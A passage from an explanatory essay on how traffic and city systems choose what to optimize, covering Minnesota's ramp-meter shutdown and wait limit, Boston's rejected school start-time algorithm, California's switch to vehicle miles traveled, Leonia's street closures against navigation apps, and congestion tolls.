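| Random cities or separate districts for a year | Yes, with enough of them | Yes, with enough of them |

All of these answers depend on the trial measuring the whole network. A switchback test that counted only stops on Chaoyang Road would give a precise result for drivers there but miss any delay on the cross streets. In the Cottbus simulation, researchers found the harm because they measured trips across the whole area as well as in the center.

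Arora and Kreidieh suggest using their experimental approach for signals too. Google's separate Green Light project already uses AI to optimize traffic lights. A city could alternate old and new timings by day to measure the immediate effect, then leave the new ones on in randomly chosen districts for a year to see how traffic responds. In both stages, it would need to record waiting times on side streets and at crossings, bus delays, and the total number of trips.

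## The Twin Cities ramp-meter shutdown and the limit on waiting

In the autumn of 2000, Minnesota switched off every freeway ramp meter in Minneapolis and St. Paul for nearly eight weeks. The state legislature had ordered the test after drivers complained about long waits on the ramps. Without the meters, crashes rose and freeway travel became much less predictable. When the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) turned the meters back on, it still aimed to move as much freeway traffic as possible, but it added a limit on how long anyone should wait.

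### How the meters chose their rates

MnDOT first tested ramp meters in 1969. By 2000 it had about 430 of them, controlling access to some 210 miles of freeway. Meters limit the number of vehicles joining a freeway to what it can carry. They also break up groups of cars arriving from a nearby traffic light, which makes merging easier.

The software, called ZONE, divided each freeway into zones. A zone began where traffic usually flowed freely and ended at a bottleneck, and the software tried to let in only as many vehicles as could get out. The balance it aimed for, as set out by Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, was

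M + F = X + B + S − (A + U).

The left side counts the vehicles the meters control, M from local streets and F from other freeways. On the right, X is the number leaving at exits, B is the capacity of the bottleneck, and S is any spare room in the zone. A is the traffic already on the freeway when it enters the zone, and U is the traffic from ramps without meters. ZONE compared current flows with targets based on the previous 15 days and set a metering rate to match. A second rule checked for jams farther down the freeway, and each meter used the stricter of the two rates.

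Neither rule depended on how many cars were waiting on the ramp. If 600 vehicles an hour arrive at a ramp and the meter admits 480, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last one will take another 15 minutes to reach the freeway. When Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated one November afternoon under ZONE, drivers joining Highway 169 from westbound Highway 55 waited almost 10 minutes on average, and the longest wait was 22 minutes. On some ramps, queues backed up into the intersections behind them.

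The *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), Cambridge Systematics' report for the state on the shutdown, found that the average peak-period wait at a meter was only 2.3 minutes on the four freeways studied. Drivers in most of the surveyed corridors estimated five or six minutes, which was about right for the busiest hour. Drivers in a ramp queue can see how long the meter delays them, but not how much slower the freeway would be without it. State Senator Dick Day took up drivers' complaints, and in 2000 the legislature required MnDOT to turn the meters off and study what happened.

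### Nearly eight weeks without meters

The study cost $651,600. Its advisory committee, which helped choose the consultants and the measures, included four state legislators as well as representatives of motorists, a warehouse company and the transit agency.

Cambridge Systematics collected data with the meters on from September 11 to October 15. On October 16, MnDOT set all the meters to flashing yellow and left them that way until December 8. The researchers excluded data from the first week of the shutdown to give drivers time to adjust. They measured traffic on sections of four freeways (I-494, I-94, I-35W and I-35E) and on several parallel streets, held four focus groups, and surveyed 1,500 travelers by telephone, half before the shutdown and half during it. Traffic cameras, message signs and incident crews operated as usual throughout.

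| Peak-period measure | Change with the meters off |
|---|---|
| Freeway traffic volume | −9% |
| Freeway travel time | +22% (2.5 minutes over about nine miles) |
| Unpredictability of freeway travel time | +91% (1.9 minutes) |
| Wait on the ramp | −2.31 minutes per vehicle |
| Unpredictability of the time spent on the ramp | −1.85 minutes |
| Crashes on metered freeways and ramps | +26%, after adjusting for the season |

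The raw crash count rose much more, from 261 to 476. Crashes normally increase in late autumn as the days shorten and the weather worsens, and figures from the two previous years suggested that 377 would have happened anyway. Sideswipe crashes tripled, which is consistent with cars merging in groups again.

This was a before-and-after study of one region in one autumn, with no comparison region where the meters stayed on. If the weather in November 2000 was worse than in a typical November, the seasonal adjustment would be too small, and the estimated effect of the shutdown would include some crashes caused by weather. Later data offer some support for the finding. From January to July 2001, when the meters were back on but running at fast rates, crashes were about 15 percent above the average for the same months of 1998 to 2000.

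Drivers also had less than two months to adjust. Cambridge Systematics thought the missing 9 percent of freeway traffic had probably moved to other times of day or to streets where nobody was counting. A longer shutdown might have done less harm if people had found better times to travel, or more harm because the freeway is more attractive for short trips when there is no wait on the ramp.

Shutting off all the meters had an advantage over shutting off a few, because drivers couldn't avoid the test by moving to a different entrance. But the researchers measured only four corridors, and their benefit figures leave out reports of heavier congestion on unmetered freeways farther from the center.

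### A $40 million benefit with almost no time saved

Cambridge Systematics estimated what the meters were worth by extending the results from the four corridors to the whole network and putting a price on each effect.

| Effect of the meters over a year | Amount | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time saved | 25,121 hours | $0.2 million |
| Unexpected delay avoided | 2.6 million hours | $25.4 million |
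| Crashes avoided | 1,041 | $18.2 million |
| Pollution avoided | 1,161 tons | $4.1 million |
| Extra fuel burned | 5.5 million gallons | −$8.0 million |
| Total | | $40.0 million |

The meters cost about $2.6 million a year, and their benefits were 15 times that. The benefits were still five times the cost of MnDOT's entire congestion-management system, which includes cameras and other equipment the region would need anyway.

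Travel time, which most traffic control theory tries to minimize, contributes less than 1 percent of the total. The saving is about 100 hours per working day for the whole region. That is hard to reconcile with the same report's estimate that the average commuter's freeway trip took at least five minutes longer without meters. If just 10,000 commuters had lost a net three minutes each, the daily loss would have been 500 hours. The small figure may reflect real differences between corridors, since some trips did get faster, but it is too uncertain to show that the meters saved time overall.

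The largest item, unexpected delay, measures how much travel times vary. The calculation values a minute of unexpected delay the same as a minute of ordinary travel. Cambridge Systematics considered this cautious, because other research suggests that unexpected delay could matter three times as much to people. Without this item, the benefits would still be $14.6 million, almost twice the cost of the full system. If the crash savings were also left out, the meters would show a net loss of $3.6 million.

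The fuel estimate is the weakest. It depends only on average speed, so it counts slower traffic as a saving and ignores the fuel drivers waste in stop-and-go traffic. The follow-up report, Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), puts the extra fuel at 22,246 gallons instead of 5.5 million and the rise in crashes at 24 percent instead of 26, but leaves the total benefit at about $40 million.

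### Long trips and short trips

Ramp meters delay people making short trips and save time for people making long ones, which the averages do not show. Without meters, freeway travel took about 2.5 minutes longer over nine miles, or 17 seconds a mile. At that rate, a driver who waits 2.3 minutes at a meter has to travel a little over eight miles on the freeway to make up the time.

| Freeway trip | Wait at the meter | Time saved on the freeway | Net effect of metering |
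|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 2.3 min | 0.8 min | 1.5 min slower |
| 9 miles | 2.3 min | 2.5 min | 0.2 min faster |
| 18 miles | 2.3 min | 5.0 min | 2.7 min faster |
| 18 miles, starting beyond the meters | none | 5.0 min | 5.0 min faster |

The last row covers many people, because only 54 percent of peak travelers in the test corridors regularly had to stop at a working meter. The others started outside the metered area, used ramps where the meter was flashing yellow, or drove in the carpool lanes that bypass the queue.

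Transportation researchers Zhang and Levinson also studied the Twin Cities meters and likewise found that metering helps long trips more than short ones. During the shutdown, people who had the longest trips or lived farthest from the center were the most likely to say that traffic had become worse. Drivers on I-494 thought their trips had become longer, while drivers on I-35W thought theirs had become shorter, and their impressions generally matched the traffic data.

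So a driver living near the center could be right to complain about the meters even though the region as a whole benefited from them. Cambridge Systematics recommended that MnDOT work with the people affected to define new objectives and limits, which might cover ramp waits, safety and how commutes differ by location.

### Shorter queues and slower freeways

By the end of the test, MnDOT clearly could not bring back its old strategy but had no obvious replacement, according to *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014), an article on the Minnesota transportation site streets.mn. When the department resumed metering in December 2000, it left some meters off and ran the rest at their fastest rate for only four hours a day.

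The follow-up evaluation in September 2001 found no queues at the meters in the study corridors. Freeway speeds were 5 to 10 percent lower than with full metering in 2000, trips took 5 to 10 percent longer, and the freeways carried 5 percent less traffic. The researchers collected these data between September 10 and 28, almost entirely after the September 11 attacks, when people may have been traveling less or differently.

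Travelers liked the meters better this way. Their satisfaction with the meters rose from 5.0 in 2000 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, although their estimates of time spent on the freeway also rose, from 20 minutes to 24. In three surveys, random samples of residents said what they wanted MnDOT to do with the meters.

| | Full metering, 2000 | Meters off, 2000 | Fast metering, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
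| Continue as now | 24% | 8% | 26% |
| Modify the system | 55% | 70% | 60% |
| Shut it down | 21% | 23% | 14% |

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), a summary of the follow-up study, attributes the drop in support for a shutdown, from 21 to about 14 percent, to strategies that limited waiting. But MnDOT had not yet set a four-minute limit. It activated the new automated timing in March 2002, at first on 30 percent of the meters. The 14 percent therefore reflects opinion when hardly anyone had to wait.

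Respondents to the 2001 survey also rated an option with longer waits than the current ones but a limit of six minutes. It scored 3.9 out of 10, slightly below the 4.2 for shutting down all the meters permanently. The survey did not include a four-minute limit, so it gives little indication of how people would feel about the system MnDOT was about to introduce.

### How the four-minute limit works

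The new software, Stratified Zone Metering, still tried to maximize freeway traffic. It now had to do so without making anyone wait more than four minutes on a ramp from a local street, or two minutes on a ramp between freeways. Every 30 seconds it calculated new rates in four steps:

1. Estimate how many cars are waiting on each ramp, and divide by the time limit to get a minimum rate. With 30 cars and a limit of four minutes, the meter must release at least 7.5 cars a minute, or 450 an hour.
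2. Calculate how many vehicles the ramps in a zone can add without overloading the freeway, using much the same balance as ZONE.
3. Divide that number among the ramps in proportion to demand.
4. Raise any ramp that falls below its minimum, and subtract the difference from the others.

Suppose a two-lane bottleneck can carry 3,900 vehicles an hour. The freeway brings 3,300 into the zone, unmetered ramps add 200, and 600 leave at exits, so there is room for 1,000 more. Two metered ramps have demands of 800 and 450 an hour, so their proportional shares are 640 and 360. If 30 cars are waiting on the second ramp, its minimum release rate is 450, so it gets 450 and the first ramp gets 550.

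The software repeated these steps for every stretch of freeway between two and seven detector stations long, or up to about three miles. Because the stretches overlapped, engineers no longer had to identify the bottlenecks in advance. A ramp in several stretches got the lowest rate any of them required, as long as that rate was above the ramp's minimum.

When every ramp is at its minimum, the meters have to let in more cars than the freeway can carry. This can happen early in a rush hour. At the earlier ramp, 600 cars an hour arrive and the freeway has room for 480. After 16 minutes, 32 cars are waiting and the minimum rate has reached 480. The limit then forces the rate up, and about ten minutes later the meter is releasing cars almost as fast as they arrive. The queue levels off at 40 cars, whereas without the limit it had reached 120 after an hour and was still growing.

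In practice, the limit took effect even earlier on some ramps. Because the software had no direct count of the queue, it estimated the number of waiting cars by multiplying the distance from the meter to a detector near the top of the ramp by a density that depended only on the recent release rate, in effect assuming that the ramp was full. Under this formula, a meter with 1,000 feet of queuing space could never release fewer than about 535 cars an hour, even if only a few were waiting.

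### What the limit cost

Michalopoulos and colleagues compared the new software with ZONE and with no metering in a detailed traffic simulation. They modeled 12 miles of Highway 169 and 11 miles of I-94, using traffic data from three afternoons on each road during the 2000 shutdown. The ranges in the table cover the three afternoons.

| Effect of metering with the limit, 3 to 6 p.m. | Highway 169 | I-94 |
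|---|---|---|
| **Compared with ZONE** | | |
| Delay on ramps | −73% to −81% | −63% to −64% |
| Delay on the freeway | +342% to +532% | +138% to +202% |
| Total travel time, ramps included | +6% to +51% | +8% to +27% |
| **Compared with no meters** | | |
| Delay on the freeway | about 0 to −14% | −2% to −8% |
| Total travel time, ramps included | +0.5% to +6% | +4% to +8% |

The limit shortened ramp waits, as drivers had asked. On the ramp from westbound Highway 55, the average wait fell from almost 10 minutes to 13 seconds. But the extra delay on the freeway outweighed the time saved on the ramps on all six afternoons. Total travel time was even slightly higher than with no meters. The meters still made freeway traffic smoother, with up to 24 percent fewer stops than without them, which may have prevented some crashes.

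The software's inaccurate queue estimates may have been a bigger problem than the four-minute limit. On one of the simulated afternoons, the longest wait stayed under two minutes at 13 of Highway 169's 17 meters, while three other meters exceeded their limits. Better estimates would have let the software hold more cars on most ramps without breaking the rule. *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control Strategy*, a 2006 paper on this problem, describes a better way to calculate each ramp's minimum rate.

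ZONE also performs better in the simulation than in the shutdown study. Dividing one comparison by the other implies that ZONE cut total travel time by between 1 and 30 percent compared with no meters, whereas the field study found almost no saving. In the simulation, the same vehicles entered at the same ramps under all three systems. Real drivers could avoid a long ramp queue by taking another route or leaving earlier, so the limit's true effect on travel time could be quite different.

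Michalopoulos and colleagues concluded that ZONE was still the better choice if only total performance mattered, but that engineers would increasingly have to consider fairness too. They suggested testing several limits before installing a system, and possibly using different limits for different ramps or times of day.

### The limit today

MnDOT has since replaced this software but kept the limit on waiting. The newer system measures density, the number of vehicles per mile of lane, instead of flow. The old system couldn't distinguish 1,000 cars passing a point at 20 miles an hour from 1,000 passing at 60, the Minneapolis Star Tribune explained. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that the newer system improved traffic on both the freeway and the ramps in a field test that compared the two systems in the same months of successive years. So at least some of the first version's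 drawbacks were avoidable.

MnDOT's *Ramp meters* page still lists four minutes and two minutes as the longest acceptable waits at the region's 433 meters. In IRIS, the department's control software, managers can change each meter's maximum wait separately from the metering algorithm. In 2023 the department activated five meters on Highway 610, the first new metered corridor in more than twenty years.

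A recent funding proposal to LCCMR, a Minnesota commission that recommends environmental projects, would add max-pressure control to IRIS. The proposer reports proving that max-pressure control maximizes throughput for the whole freeway system, and that it outperforms the current algorithm in simulations. ZONE's objective was also maximum throughput, so how long drivers wait on a ramp would again depend on whether the new algorithm has to respect the limit on waiting.

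## Public disputes over what a city system should optimize

Minnesota limited waits at its ramp meters only after drivers complained to the legislature. People elsewhere have also rejected or replaced an objective that someone else chose. Boston parents stopped a school timetable that an algorithm produced, and California stopped treating delay to cars as environmental harm. A small New Jersey town tried to keep navigation apps from sending drivers down its side streets.

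Cases like these can reveal which values an objective left out, because the people who held those values complained in public. The cases can't show how often objectives go wrong, because newspapers rarely cover a timetable that everyone accepts, and people who lose a little or can't get to a public meeting may not appear in the record.

### Boston's school start times

In the winter of 2016, Boston's public school district launched a national competition for a better way to plan its bus routes. MIT professor Dimitris Bertsimas and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020) describes software that assigns students to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns buses to them. The district used it to cut its bus fleet by 7 percent in the summer of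 2017. The new routes saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, according to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

The team also worked on school start times, which affect the bus budget because one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Suppose three schools need 30 buses each. The same 30 buses can serve all three if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, but the district needs 90 if they all start at 8:30. Ito recounts in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that Boston had wanted to change its start times for decades, but nobody had found a way without tripling the cost.

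In a 2019 paper, *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin treated this as a choice of one start time per school that minimizes a sum of two kinds of cost. With tₛ for the start time of school s, the total is

Σ c(s, tₛ) + Σ d(s, tₛ; s′, tₛ′).

The costs c apply to individual schools and are high when a time is bad for a school's students. The costs d apply to pairs of schools and are low when buses can easily serve one and then the other. The formula doesn't determine what makes a time bad for students. The district wanted high schools to start later so teenagers could sleep, and elementary schools to finish earlier so young children could get home before dark. It also wanted to spend less, protect special education programs and reduce the gap between white and minority students.

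By these measures, the plan did very well. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. would have dropped from 74 percent to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4 p.m. from 33 percent to 15 percent. The district would have saved another $12 million a year, although The Regulatory Review gives a figure of up to $15 million. About 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular time. Under the old schedule, white students were the most likely to start then, but only 39 percent of them did.

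To meet its scheduling goals, Boston Public Schools would have had to change the start times of 85 percent of its schools, by a median of one hour. According to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), seventeen schools would have opened at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m.

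### What the parents objected to

Families saw the list on a Thursday night in December 2017, and by Sunday morning a petition against it had more than 4,500 signatures. It later passed 8,000. Many of the signers objected to what would happen at their own school, but not to later start times for high schools.

Under the plan, the Mendell Elementary School in Roxbury was going to finish at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10. One father there told WBUR that after-school care would cost parents thousands of dollars more. The plan counted the district's spending on buses but not families' spending on childcare. If 6,000 families had each paid an extra $2,000 a year, the total would have equaled the district's $12 million in savings.

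The Henderson School in Dorchester teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other students, from kindergarten to twelfth grade. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, and it wanted high schools to start later. It nevertheless moved the Henderson's start time from 8:30 to 7:15. One family there already needed almost two hours in the morning to get a three-year-old with a feeding tube ready for school. The district's suggestions for coping included after-school programs, letters to employers and a transfer to another school, but not changing an individual school's start time. Changing one school's time is not simple, because it affects the bus costs of the others.

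District officials had held public meetings beforehand and run a survey that drew more than 10,000 responses. Respondents overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8 and 8:30, which the bus fleet could not provide for everyone. But a preference for 8:15 doesn't show how a family would cope with a move from 9:30 to 7:15, and The Regulatory Review faults the consultation for not explaining how individual schedules would change.

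Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on December 22, two weeks after the school committee had approved it. In a letter quoted in the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), he defended the schedule's goals but conceded that it disrupted families more than the district had intended. Boston kept the new bus routes.

### Was the plan unfair, or just badly explained?

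Joi Ito, then at MIT, first sided with the protesters. He co-signed a Boston Globe op-ed arguing that people should blame the political process that had set the city's priorities rather than the algorithm. He became more sympathetic to the plan after the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protest in which nearly all the parents were white, while white families made up about 15 percent of the school population. Ito concluded that the plan was better for most people, but that those it helped had followed it less closely than those it hurt. He also concluded that parents would have agreed it was an improvement overall if they had understood what it was optimizing.

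The photograph is weak evidence of what the other 85 percent wanted, because parents with inflexible jobs are less able to attend a protest. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, arguing that lower-income households would find it hardest to adjust. The district's equity measure counted how many students in each group got a good start time but not how hard the change would be for each family, so a plan could equalize start times and still be hardest on poor families.

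The researchers' own explanation for the opposition has changed. In 2020, Bertsimas and colleagues, who included two school officials, attributed it to the size of the changes. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin write in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) that the plan failed because people felt excluded from the process. If the changes were too big, the objective needed a larger penalty for disruption or a limit on how much any school's schedule could change. If people felt excluded, a schedule with smaller changes might still have failed.

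Delarue and Martin later helped San Francisco change the start times of its 133 schools. Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, that the team had stopped looking for the single best schedule and instead gave officials a spreadsheet where they could select constraints and see the best schedules that met them. The team also used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut computing time from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff.

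San Francisco's success doesn't show which explanation of Boston's failure is right. Officials could explore the options themselves and see how much each schedule would disrupt existing routines, so the process addressed both complaints. The city also had advantages Boston lacked. A new state law required later start times, and families had already lost their old routines because classes were online when the district chose the schedule.

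More consultation would not have removed the conflict in Boston. The Regulatory Review suggests that families might have chosen stability over change if they could have experimented with the model. The old schedule favored white students, so staying closer to it would have meant less equity.

### California's measure of traffic harm

In Boston, a new objective failed because it left out the disruption that change would cause. In California, the problem was an old objective that had shaped cities for decades. When a city reviewed the environmental effects of a new building, it usually judged traffic by level of service, a grade from A to F. At a junction with signals, the grade depends on the average delay per vehicle. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, gives an A for up to 10 seconds, a D for 35 to 55 and an F for more than 80.

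Many cities set D as the lowest acceptable grade. In those cities, a project that pushed a junction from D to E had a "significant" effect, which the California Environmental Quality Act required the developer to study and, where feasible, reduce. In practice, the objective was to keep average delay below 55 seconds at every junction near a new project. This objective was local in all three senses, because it applied to individual junctions, treated travel patterns as fixed and counted only vehicles.

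An example with invented numbers shows how this penalized dense building.

| | Apartments downtown | Houses at the city's edge |
|---|---|---|
| New homes | 200 | 200 |
| Driving per household per day | 20 miles | 60 miles |
| Total new driving per day | 4,000 miles | 12,000 miles |
| Delay at the worst nearby junction | 53 s, rising to 57 s | 15 s, rising to 18 s |
| Level of service | D, falling to E | B, unchanged |
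| Significant traffic effect | Yes | No |

The downtown apartments fail the test although their residents drive a third as much as those in the houses at the edge. Traffic from elsewhere had already brought the downtown junction close to its limit, but the last developer to arrive has to build fewer apartments or pay for another turning lane. The extra lane makes the street wider for pedestrians to cross and leaves room for more cars. The houses add far more driving but pass because it is spread over junctions with spare capacity.

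Judging streets by delay per vehicle also counted against bus and bicycle lanes. Replacing a car lane with a bus lane can let more people through a junction but increase the delay per vehicle. In 2006 a judge barred San Francisco from carrying out its bicycle plan until the city had studied the plan's environmental effects, including the delay to cars. The ban lasted until 2010.

California's Senate Bill 743, passed in 2013, provided that delay to cars would no longer count as a significant environmental effect once the state adopted a new measure. The new criteria were to promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, better networks for walking, cycling and transit, and a mix of land uses. State planners chose vehicle miles traveled, the total distance vehicles travel because of a project. The rule became mandatory statewide on July 1, 2020.

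California's *Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (2018) suggests that new housing should generate at least 15 percent less driving per resident than the existing average. Where people drive 20 miles a day, the threshold would be 17. Cities can generally presume that a project within half a mile of a major transit stop meets the standard. Developers can no longer resolve a traffic problem in the environmental review by widening a junction, because a wider junction doesn't shorten trips.

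### Induced travel

Measuring distance also changes how road widening is assessed. Under level of service, a new lane counts as a benefit because it spreads the same cars over more space. But people drive more when driving becomes quicker. Some switch from the train or make trips they would have skipped, and over several years, households and businesses move to places the faster road has made convenient. Transport economists call the additional driving induced travel. Unlike the route changes in the Knight-Pigou-Downs example, induced travel includes new and longer trips.

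In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) estimated how much more people drive when interstate highways in American metropolitan areas are expanded. Because governments build more roads where they expect more traffic, they used differences in road building that they could trace to a 1947 highway plan, nineteenth-century railroads and the routes of early explorers. They found that 10 percent more lane-miles led to about 10.3 percent more driving. The increase came from residents, trucks and people moving into the area, and little of it was diverted from other roads.

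At that rate, widening does not reduce congestion in the long run. Suppose a region's 100 lane-miles of highway carry 1.5 million vehicle-miles a day, or 15,000 per lane-mile. If the region adds 10 lane-miles and driving rises by 10 percent, each lane-mile still carries 15,000. Some estimates are lower. In a 2014 review of the research for California's air-quality regulator, Handy and Boarnet estimated that 10 percent more capacity increases driving by 3 to 6 percent in the short run and 6 to 10 percent in the long run. If driving rose by 7.5 percent, traffic per lane-mile would fall by a little over 2 percent.

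These are regional averages and can be wrong for a particular road. The additional trips also benefit the people who make them, even if nobody travels faster. For example, a congested highway might carry 10 percent more people to jobs they prefer.

### Since the change

The new rule took effect in July 2020, when the pandemic had already disrupted travel, so comparing statewide driving before and after would show almost nothing about the rule. It is easier to see how the rule changed what officials have to study. Caltrans, the state transportation department, adopted vehicle miles traveled as a measure for its own highway projects. Volker, Lee and Handy, in *Induced Vehicle Travel in the Environmental Review Process* (2020), had checked the reviews of five earlier California highway expansions and found that they generally underestimated induced travel or failed to discuss it.

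Under the environmental law, an agency can approve a project even when the review finds significant effects, as long as it explains why the benefits outweigh them. Caltrans did so in 2024 for new lanes on Interstate 80 between Davis and Sacramento, and environmental groups sued. Local governments may still choose another measure for their own road projects. Although Senate Bill 743 removed delay from environmental review, they can also enforce level of service through other planning rules.

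Critics say the new measure shifts the penalty to people who can't afford to live near jobs and transit. The land-use lawyer Jennifer Hernandez argued in *Green Jim Crow* (2021) that California's climate policies, including its limits on driving, do the most harm to working-class and minority families. Housing at the edge of a region often cannot meet the 15 percent standard, and its developers have few practical ways to make residents drive less. If the cost stops construction, some would-be buyers may move even farther away and drive more than before. The threshold compares a project with the existing average, so it doesn't count this extra driving.

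Vehicle miles traveled is also a rough proxy for the harm of driving. A mile in an electric car at midnight counts the same as a mile in a diesel truck at rush hour. If someone spends ten more minutes in traffic each day without driving any farther, the total doesn't change.

In 2025 the legislature changed the system again, exempting most urban infill housing from environmental review, so many of the dense buildings that level of service used to penalize no longer need either traffic measure. It also let other developers offset the driving their projects generate by paying into a state fund for affordable housing near transit.

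### Leonia and the navigation apps

Unlike California, which could replace its measure by passing a law, Leonia, New Jersey, had no control over the objective that was causing it trouble. The borough covers 1.6 square miles near the George Washington Bridge, and commuters to New York had cut through it for years. Navigation apps, designed to minimize each driver's expected travel time, made the shortcuts available to everyone. Leonia's police chief, Tom Rowe, complained that the apps searched for faster routes without necessarily accounting for where those routes went, according to the South China Morning Post's *Little town near New York shuts its streets*.

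Such an objective treats a residential street as just a road with a certain travel time. BTPM's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018) quotes a resident who said she sometimes needed 10 or 15 minutes to back out of her driveway through the line of cars. The calculation left out her delay and the danger to children walking to school. Mayor Judah Zeigler said that about 4,000 cars normally entered Leonia at rush hour, and 12,000 when traffic backed up at the bridge.

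Zeigler said the borough had been working with Waze and Google Maps, but the apps could remove its streets only if the streets had restricted access. On January 22, 2018, Leonia therefore closed 60 side streets to most outsiders from 6 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 9 p.m. every day, leaving three main roads open. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and other drivers risked a $200 fine unless they had a destination in the borough. The closures limited which roads the apps could use but left their objective unchanged.

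The limit needed little policing, and by May the police had issued no citations. Zeigler was not worried about drivers who pretended to be visiting a shop, because the main purpose was to stop the apps from recommending the streets. Waze updated its map and publicly praised the borough. BTPM reported that traffic moved back to the main roads.

### The neighbors and the shops

The closures in turn left out people in neighboring Englewood, some of whom used Leonia's streets for ordinary errands. They told CBS News, in *I Totally Changed My Life*, that a three-minute trip now took 45 minutes and that drivers whom Leonia had turned away were clogging their roads. A councilman said he had seen two dozen cars in ten minutes on a street that the drivers would otherwise have had no reason to use. Rowe replied that Englewood residents were free to use the road in question, but some said that police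 had stopped or refused them.

Leonia's own merchants complained too. A bakery owner reported that sales had fallen by at least 30 percent, and a dry cleaner was making more deliveries because customers were afraid to drive in, according to CBS News' *Leonia's Traffic Ban Faces Backlash From Businesses*. Customers were allowed in at any hour, but the signs exempted only "residents", which Zeigler admitted was a mistake. Merchants marched to the borough hall on February 15. Zeigler called their figures anecdotal, according to Olohan's *Concerns over Leonia road closures*. The losses are plausible, but no one seems to have compared sales with those of shops in nearby towns, so their size is unknown.

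### Who decides about a shared street

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer whose commute took her through Leonia, sued the borough eight days after the closures began, and the state transportation department joined the case. In August 2018 a judge struck down the ordinances because one of the affected roads, Grand Avenue, was a state highway and Leonia had not asked for the state's approval (*Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, New Jersey Superior Court, Law Division, 2018). The ruling did not weigh quiet streets against faster commutes. CBS News reported that the judge also told the borough to notify Waze and other apps that the streets were open again.

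Leonia passed revised ordinances banning through traffic on about 55 streets. The state transportation commissioner rejected them, saying towns had no power to impose such bans. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, sent the matter back to her in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020) because she had not examined the borough's evidence. She examined it and rejected the ordinances again. The same court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022), more than four years after the first signs went up.

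By then the two sides disagreed about whether the problem existed. The commissioner found that Leonia's evidence still relied on a 1998 report, and that the state's traffic counts did not link the borough's rush-hour traffic to drivers leaving the highway for local streets. That contradicts Zeigler's account. The court did not decide the question itself, because it defers to agency findings that have enough support. Both sides could be partly right. Zeigler's figure of 12,000 cars was for days when the bridge backed up, and a count on ordinary days would miss that traffic. His figure also covers every car that entered the borough, including cars that stayed on the main roads and cars whose drivers never opened an app.

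Weehawken, also in New Jersey, followed Leonia's example, and Fremont, California, banned certain turns during commuting hours, according to the Butler Eagle. Rosa argued that if every town did what Leonia had done, everyone would have to use a highway to get anywhere. A town that closes its streets becomes quieter but sends traffic to its neighbors, much as a driver who follows an app saves time but delays others.

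New Jersey law gives the state a veto over local traffic rules that affect its highways. The commissioner's test is whether a rule serves "safety and the expedition of traffic on the public highways". Leonia's residents could argue that their streets had become dangerous, but the test gives no separate weight to quiet streets or to being able to leave their driveways.

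## Writing objectives for controllers that react to one another

Drivers who cut through Leonia saved time by delaying other people, and neither they nor their apps had to account for that delay. Economists recommend charging for such delays.

### Tolls equal to the delay a driver causes

For a road with x vehicles and travel time t(x), the toll is the part of marginal cost that falls on other people, which is the flow times the slope of the travel-time function:

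toll = x · t′(x).

The result is an amount of time, which the city converts to money using an estimate of what an hour is worth to drivers.

In Pigou's two-road example, the quick road takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, so the slope is 1 and the toll is worth x hours. At the system optimum, x = 1/2 and the toll is worth half an hour. Counting this toll as time, the quick road takes x + 1/2 hours and the slow road takes one hour. These are equal at x = 1/2, so self-interested drivers split evenly between the roads, and average travel time drops from 60 minutes to 45.

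The drivers have gained nothing yet. Half of them spend an hour on the slow road, as before, and the others drive for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes of their time. If an hour is worth $20, the toll is $10 and the city collects an average of $5 per driver, which is the entire benefit. Everyone is better off only if the city returns the money or spends it on something people value.

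The same rule removes Braess's paradox. With six drivers, the toll is worth 30 minutes on each narrow road and 3 minutes on each wide one. Travel time plus toll is 83 + 33 = 116 minutes on the old routes and at least 70 + 60 = 130 minutes on the route over the new link, so nobody takes the new route.

The possible gain may be smaller in real networks. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) reports that total travel time at user equilibrium is typically only a few percent above the optimum, well below the 11 to 22 percent estimated for Singapore. To capture the whole gain, a city would have to price every road separately, adjust each price as traffic changed, and assign the same value to everyone's time. A $10 toll may keep a poor driver in a hurry off the faster road but not a rich driver with time to spare.

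### New York's congestion charge

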